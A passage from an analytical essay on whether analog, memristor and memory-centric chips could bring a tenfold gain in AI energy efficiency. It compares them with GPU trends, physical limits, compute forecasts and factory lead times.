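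That comparison leaves out the less computationally demanding methods that large developers use. A full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Practical methods approximate the matrix with smaller blocks, but each block changes during training, and the array must be reprogrammed to match.

Wu and colleagues list earlier experiments in which analog arrays held all of a network's main weights. The largest network on real hardware had 205,000 weights, and the largest in simulation had 34 million. Their own simulation trained transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters on ordinary web text, using a model of lithium-ion ECRAM and digital updates.

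The analog model with 30 million parameters reached a loss of 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. With analog training, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231, where N is the number of parameters. At that rate, the analog model would need about 34% more parameters to match the digital model's loss and, because the training data grew in proportion to the parameters, about 1.8 times the compute. Digital training improved slightly faster with size (N^−0.238), so there is no sign in the simulations that the gap closes in larger models.

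They also assumed 16-bit converters at the inputs and 9-bit converters at the outputs, but did not estimate how much energy the converters would use. Such converters could easily use as much energy as the arrays save, so the result shows only that the training method works at this size.

By the 6 × N × D rule, their largest run represents about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Meta used about 20 million times as much compute to train its 405-billion-parameter model. Even if the compute used for analog training grew fivefold a year, as it has for leading models, it would take more than ten years to reach that level.

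### How inference chips could affect training

Training increasingly includes inference, since much of reinforcement learning is decode. Suppose that generating attempts accounts for 80% of a run's cost, and new hardware cuts that part to a fifth. The whole run would then cost 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 36% of the original amount.

But the weights change throughout such a run, and the inference chips need the new ones. IBM and Micron's flash macro could take about 84 minutes to program, so a thousand updates would take 58 days. Analog noise would also make the chip generate attempts with a slightly different model from the one being trained. Digital designs that keep weights in SRAM or DRAM avoid both problems. An analog chip might work if training changed only a small set of added weights kept in SRAM.

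Analog chips are better suited to generating synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another. The model that writes the text can stay unchanged for months, and developers can filter out bad answers before training on the rest. Even a chip with its weights fixed in wiring could write the text, if its model was still good enough to learn from.

Inference chips could also free GPUs for training. If a company uses half its GPUs for inference and these chips take over 80% of that work, its training capacity rises from 50% of the fleet to 90%, or 1.8-fold. That would cut the reducible loss by about 10% under the corrected Chinchilla formula. The gain would come only once, and it might be smaller in practice, because cheaper inference tends to attract more use and the company could keep the GPUs serving customers.

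## Would new hardware bring another tenfold gain?

New hardware could make some uses of language models ten times as energy-efficient, mainly when a machine serves one or two users at a time with short texts. Large-scale serving and training will probably gain much less. Conventional chips should become ten times as efficient anyway in roughly 7 to 16 years, so a new design has to beat the GPUs available when it is released. For developers of the leading models, ten times as much compute per dollar equals about 1.4 years of growth in compute at the current pace, or nearly six years if their budgets stop growing.

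### From a better component to a better system

Suppose a new component takes over a share f of a system's energy use and does that work s times as efficiently. The remaining share, 1 − f, stays the same, so the whole system improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of energy improved (f) | s = 10 | s = 50 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.2× | 3.3× |
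| 0.9 | 5.3× | 8.5× | 10× |
| 0.95 | 6.9× | 14.5× | 20× |

Making a component 50 times as efficient (s = 50) makes the whole system only 3.2 times as efficient if that component used 70% of the energy, but 14.5 times if it used 95%. For a tenfold gain, it must have used at least 92%. The first row uses the share that Dally measured for data movement and on-chip memory in NVIDIA's experimental chip. A design that improved only that share could barely double the chip's efficiency.

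The gain also depends on how much of the data center is counted. An H100 draws up to 700 W, but Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts peak demand at 1,700 W per GPU, including the network, CPUs, cooling and power distribution. The GPU itself accounts for 41% of that. Replacing it with a chip that uses a fiftieth of the power, and changing nothing else, would reduce the data center's total power by a factor of 1.7. The true gain would be larger because the new chip would need less cooling, but the CPUs and the network would still draw power.

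### At what batch size does analog stop saving energy?

Each time a GPU reads the weights, it uses them for every request in the batch, so a crossbar's energy advantage shrinks as the batch grows. Published specifications allow a rough estimate of the batch size at which the advantage disappears, though nobody has measured two complete systems side by side.

By Ma and Patterson's figures, an HBM4 stack uses 40 W to deliver 1,638 GB/s:

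40 W / 1,638 GB/s = 24.4 picojoules per byte, or 12.2 per 4-bit weight

A GB200 chip performs 10¹⁶ operations per second at 4 bits and draws up to 1,200 W. That is 0.12 picojoules per operation, or 0.24 for the multiplication and addition that each weight requires. At 8 bits it is 0.48. The flash macro from IBM and Micron reaches 4.2 TOPS/W, which also works out to 0.48 picojoules per weight. If B requests share each reading, the comparison is

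GPU: 12.2/B + 0.24 picojoules

flash macro: 0.48 picojoules

| Requests sharing each reading | GPU, 4-bit arithmetic | GPU, 8-bit arithmetic | Flash macro | Macro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.45 pJ | 12.69 pJ | 0.48 pJ | 26–27× |
| 8 | 1.77 pJ | 2.01 pJ | 0.48 pJ | 3.7–4.2× |
| 64 | 0.43 pJ | 0.67 pJ | 0.48 pJ | 0.9–1.4× |

With 4-bit arithmetic, the GPU matches the macro when about 52 requests share a reading. The macro's advantage exceeds tenfold only when fewer than three requests do. The fairest figure probably lies between those in the two GPU columns, since the macro takes 8-bit inputs but its weights are accurate to less than 4 bits.

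The crossbar compares better with a GPU on mixture-of-experts models, because each weight applies to only a fraction of the requests in a batch. In Kimi K2.6 that fraction is about one in 31, so the GPU needs a batch of roughly 1,600 requests to match the crossbar.

Long texts reduce the crossbar's advantage, because both machines have to read the KV cache. The next table gives the estimated energy per token for Kimi K2.6 in a 100,000-token coding session with a 3 GB cache. The estimates assume that both machines keep the cache in HBM4 and that the GPU uses 4-bit arithmetic.

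| Energy per token | GPU, 1 request | Flash macros, 1 request | GPU, 1,000 requests | Flash macros, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 391 mJ | 0 | 12 mJ | 0 |
| Multiplying by weights | 8 mJ | 15 mJ | 8 mJ | 15 mJ |
| Reading the KV cache | 73 mJ | 73 mJ | 73 mJ | 73 mJ |
| Total | 472 mJ | 88 mJ | 93 mJ | 88 mJ |

For a single user, the crossbar's advantage falls from 26-fold to about 5-fold, and with 1,000 users it almost disappears. Most of the energy then goes to the cache, and analog weights do not reduce that energy.

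These estimates leave out attention's arithmetic, idle power, cooling and the energy used in manufacturing. The figure from Narayanan and colleagues covers only the arrays and the circuits next to them, whereas a machine with a trillion weights would also have to move data among about 40,000 macros. The GPU's arithmetic figure is too high because it divides the whole chip's maximum power, including some used by the memory, by its peak speed. But real GPUs rarely run at that speed, and the HBM figure omits the energy needed to carry weights across the GPU.

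The break-even point, where the crossbar loses its advantage, depends heavily on the assumptions. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a DRAM read at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 per 4-bit weight, which would raise the break-even point from 52 requests to about 85. Digital near-memory designs would lower it to between 10 and 26 requests if they improve bandwidth per watt by a factor of 2 to 5, as Ma and Patterson expect. A more efficient array could keep the advantage at any batch size. IBM's 34-array phase-change chip, at 20 TOPS/W, uses only 0.1 picojoules per weight, but storing a trillion weights at its density would take about 15 m² of silicon. No analog chip yet combines that efficiency with the flash macro's density.

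### How much room do conventional chips have?

Memristors would matter more if digital chips were about to reach a physical limit. Ho and colleagues estimated where that limit lies. Digital chips use most of their energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, so the energy for one operation is approximately

(energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

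They gave each quantity a range that future chips might reach.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The energy range for a switch starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J of heat at room temperature. Reliable transistors need 10 to 100 times more. The lower figure for the number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The upper figure is much higher because real chips also need control circuits.

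At the geometric midpoint of every range, switching takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J and charging the wires takes about the same, so one joule would power roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations of values and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

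The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve, the limit has about a 97% chance of being more than ten times the H100's efficiency. Blackwell chips have since improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.5. A tenfold gain in the efficiency of digital arithmetic is therefore probably physically possible without memristors.

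But this limit applies to arithmetic, because the estimate uses the wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit, not the much longer paths to DRAM. A machine that spends most of its energy reading weights and caches could stop improving much sooner. The estimate also excludes analog circuits, in-memory computing, optical links and reversible logic, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. It therefore leaves open whether memristors can do better.

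### How fast are GPUs improving?

Estimates of the trend in energy efficiency disagree, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that the peak speed per watt of GPUs used for machine learning rose 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a more recent figure of roughly 40% a year. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected much slower progress at the data center level. He estimated that NVIDIA's Rubin, coming about four years after the H100, would do 1.81 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt, a gain of about 16% a year.

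At these rates, a tenfold gain takes 9 years, 7 years and 16 years respectively. Recent growth at the leading laboratories fits the faster rates better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes power capacity growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year and computing capacity by about 4, which implies 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year.

### Targets

Chip researchers have set much more ambitious goals. The best known is in *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a thousandfold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years. Its thirty contributors work at universities and at companies such as NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and SK hynix. They measure efficiency as "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability or task performance per unit of energy, so better algorithms count as well as better chips.

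They divide the goal into a factor of 10 from algorithms and models, 20 from silicon and how fully it is used, and 5 from the rest of the system, but they do not derive these factors. The silicon and system factors multiply to 100, which would require a 1.58-fold gain each year for ten years. The energy-efficiency trends that Epoch AI reports would give only a factor of 12 to 29 in that time.

Much of the difference could come from using chips better. Chen and colleagues report that deployed systems often run at only 5–20% utilization, and they want large clusters to sustain at least 60%. That alone would let each chip do 3 to 12 times as much work. Energy efficiency would improve by less, since an idle chip draws less power than a busy one. Still, better scheduling and ordinary chip progress could come close to the hundredfold target without memristors.

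Chen and colleagues also predict a hundredfold gain in intelligence per joule in five years, with high confidence, and a thousandfold gain in six to ten years, with moderate confidence. Better algorithms alone might achieve this. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the central estimate for 2012 to 2023, it will fall 180-fold in five years and a thousandfold in less than seven. That rate is very uncertain, but a hundredfold gain by 2031 would be weak evidence that hardware had changed much.

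Chen and colleagues are cautious about memristors in particular. They place the broader use of analog and in-memory computing six to ten years away, and say that noise, drift and nonlinear behaviour remain "largely unresolved barriers" for large crossbars. They place high-bandwidth memory with wider connections and 3D packaging two to five years away.

*Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, proposes a similar target for scientific computing, which is to cut the energy used for each validated result to about a hundredth. It too counts savings from algorithms and software. Both papers argue for large public research programmes, which gave their writers a reason to choose ambitious round numbers.

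Ma and Patterson's estimates for memory-centric designs mostly imply gains much smaller than tenfold. If memory takes a quarter of a GPU's power, the two- to threefold saving from computing in the HBM base die would improve the whole chip's efficiency by a factor of at most 1.2. Even if the overall gain depended only on memory bandwidth per watt, near-memory designs would gain only a factor of 2 to 5. Only processors on the memory die, which Ma and Patterson consider impractical for large models in data centers, could approach a tenfold gain.

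### Predictions

Dean wrote his forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He attributed a factor of 1.65 a year to more chips and 1.35 to better performance per unit of chip area.

He assumed Rubin would perform 6,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but Dongarra and colleagues list 4,000 trillion. He also assumed a larger version of Rubin would read 19.2 TB/s from its memory in 2027, and the standard version already reads 22 TB/s. NVIDIA has improved memory bandwidth faster than he expected and arithmetic more slowly. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 1.8-fold and bandwidth 2.75-fold. Conventional GPUs are becoming better suited to decode, which leaves less room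 for a new design to improve on them.

Dean also sketched an inference chip that a leading AI company might design for itself in 2027. It would have 60 times the H100's silicon area, 200 times its memory bandwidth and 17.8 TB of HBM, at a total cost of ownership of $600,000. It would provide 13 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100, with no new kind of memory. That estimate now looks far too low, because the HBM alone would cost about $527,000 at TrendForce's 2027 forecast of $3.70 per gigabit. Whether bandwidth gets cheaper therefore depends at least as much on the memory shortage as on chip design.

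Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projections to 2031 but draws heavily on the same AI 2027 model, so it adds little independent support.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run technically feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. The table gives the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
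|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

This forecast only covers what developers could do if they spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, goes further and argues that training compute will probably keep growing on trend. The largest models of 2030 would then use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models when the report was written.

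Other forecasters expect growth to slow. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that after 2027–2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects fairly quick growth until 2029–2031, but once AI companies have about 10 GW each, it expects compute to grow little faster than price-performance improves. In both forecasts, growth slows because spending can't keep rising several-fold a year once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, even if AI keeps improving and investors stay interested.

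### What would saving energy be worth?

A tenfold gain in energy efficiency is not a tenfold gain in cost. Ho and colleagues compare the H100's price of $30,000 in 2023 with the electricity it would use at full power for five years:

0.7 kW × 43,800 hours × $0.10 per kWh ≈ $3,100

Electricity therefore makes up about 9% of the combined cost. A chip that used a tenth of the energy, at the same price and speed, would reduce that cost by only 8%. Including the rest of the server and the cooling would raise electricity's share, but it would also add hardware costs. A chip ten times as energy-efficient that costs 20% more to buy would be a worse purchase wherever power is plentiful.

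Power is often limited. Dongarra and colleagues point out that a data center can be built faster than the power plants and transmission lines it needs, so builders often must set its power budget years before they choose the chips. An operator that can get only 100 MW can do more work on the same site with efficient chips, if it can afford them.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 shows how this would work for training. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expects chips to be 4 times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long:

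27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

A further tenfold gain would cut this power requirement to about 0.6 GW, and a developer who still had 6 GW could in principle train with 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that chip manufacturing would allow only 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the largest feasible run would grow about 4.5-fold before chip supply became the limit. A new design that needed no HBM might ease that limit too, but it would require its own production lines.

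### How long would a new chip take?

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the time needed to expand production varies with scale.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year |
| Building a large data center | 1–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced factory | 4–5 years |

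Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to these delays. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. If earlier trends had continued, an AI company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times push this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the stock slows, if companies give a larger share of their computing to training.

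A memristor product faces the same delays, plus others that flash avoids. Manufacturers would have to qualify a process for making the new memory, then test how its weights drift over months of use.

Meanwhile, GPUs keep improving. If their performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, it rises 7.3-fold in five years. A chip that offers ten times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs, but takes five years to reach the market, would then offer only 1.4 times that of the GPUs on sale. The same delay would shrink a tenfold advantage in energy efficiency to less than twofold if GPUs become 40% more efficient each year.

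Software causes further delay. Ma and Patterson write that hardware advantages are "irrelevant if it's too hard for software to use". Chen and colleagues observe that new accelerators often arrive before programmers have finished tuning software for the previous generation. They describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which service providers, system designers and chip makers each wait for the others to invest.

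AI could shorten some of these steps. Chen and colleagues want AI tools to make chip design at least three times as fast within ten years, and they expect models to write and verify the low-level programs that run each operation. The formula for f and s applies to time as well as energy. Suppose a new chip needs two years of design, one year of trial production and two years to upgrade a factory. Tripling the speed of design would cut the total from 5 years to 3.7, making the whole project only 1.4 times as fast.

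Even Dean, whose scenario includes AI systems that far surpass human researchers by late 2027, expected them to have little effect on chips that year, because chip improvements keep getting harder and most of the automated research would go elsewhere. He raised his forecast for the average chip produced in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, and attributed most of the difference to chips specialised for inference. The effect could be much larger in later years, when factories could produce designs conceived in 2027.

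Building factories and power plants is harder to speed up than design. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years, so determined companies can sometimes save a lot of time. Epoch AI says robots and better planning could shorten construction further, but calls this very speculative and still expects a slowdown. Automation seems most likely to help a new kind of chip by speeding up software development, because programmers can test a change in minutes. Automating this work would also weaken one of NVIDIA's main advantages.

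### Converting a tenfold gain into time

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes ln 10 / ln g years to grow tenfold. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI's November 2026 update.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 1.4 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 |

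If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, a sudden tenfold gain in performance per dollar would let it train its future models 1.4 years earlier. Most of that fivefold growth comes from higher spending. On a fixed budget, the developer would have to wait 5.8 years for ordinary chips to deliver the same tenfold gain. If the forecasts of a slowdown are right, a tenfold gain in the early 2030s would therefore be worth several years of progress, far more than the same gain today.

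The effect on capability is less certain. Ten times the training compute would raise a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro to between 62% and 69%, according to the regressions of Mertens and colleagues. Ho and Berg estimate that the same increase would be about as large a step as the change from ordinary to reasoning models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, partly because of better data, algorithms and reasoning. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 years gives 20 points, which would overstate the contribution of compute.

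### A single jump or faster growth?

A new kind of chip could bring a one-time gain and then improve at the usual rate, or it could start a period of faster improvement. The next table compares performance per dollar, relative to today, in three cases.

| Years from now | Usual growth (1.49× a year) | Usual growth, with a tenfold jump in year 5 | Faster growth (2× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 73 | 32 |
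| 10 | 54 | 540 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 400 | 4,000 | 33,000 |

The jump is more valuable at first, but faster growth overtakes it before the tenth year. There is little reason in memristors' record to expect them to improve faster than digital chips, and the converters they need will shrink less than digital circuits. If analog chips began with a tenfold advantage but improved by only 20% a year, GPUs improving by 49% a year would catch up in less than 11 years.

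Past gains in GPUs also came as separate jumps, such as matrix units and smaller number formats, and the trend stayed steady because chip designers kept finding new ones. Memory-centric designs may be the next few jumps that keep growth at 1.49-fold a year, rather than raising it further. They would still matter in that case, because the trend would slow without them.

### Cheaper use or larger models?

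A developer can train a larger model only if training becomes cheaper too, but analog chips are much closer to being useful for inference than for training. If new hardware cut the cost of inference tenfold, a company could serve a model with ten times as many active parameters at the old price, but it would first have to train that model. Training would take ten times as much compute with the same amount of data, and about a hundred times as much with the best balance of parameters and data, because the data must grow roughly in proportion to the parameters.

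The company could instead let its existing model reason for longer, which needs no extra training compute and can raise the model's scores considerably. Analog hardware also saves the most energy when a model reasons at length for a single user, as long as the KV cache stays small. Longer reasoning is the most direct way for an inference chip to make AI more capable, although noise in the weights especially damages long chains of reasoning.

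Many customers will use more of the same service. The International Energy Agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Electricity demand from data centers still grew by 17% in 2025, as more people used AI and took up energy-intensive applications such as agents. The agency expects this demand to double by 2030, and demand from AI-focused data centers to triple.
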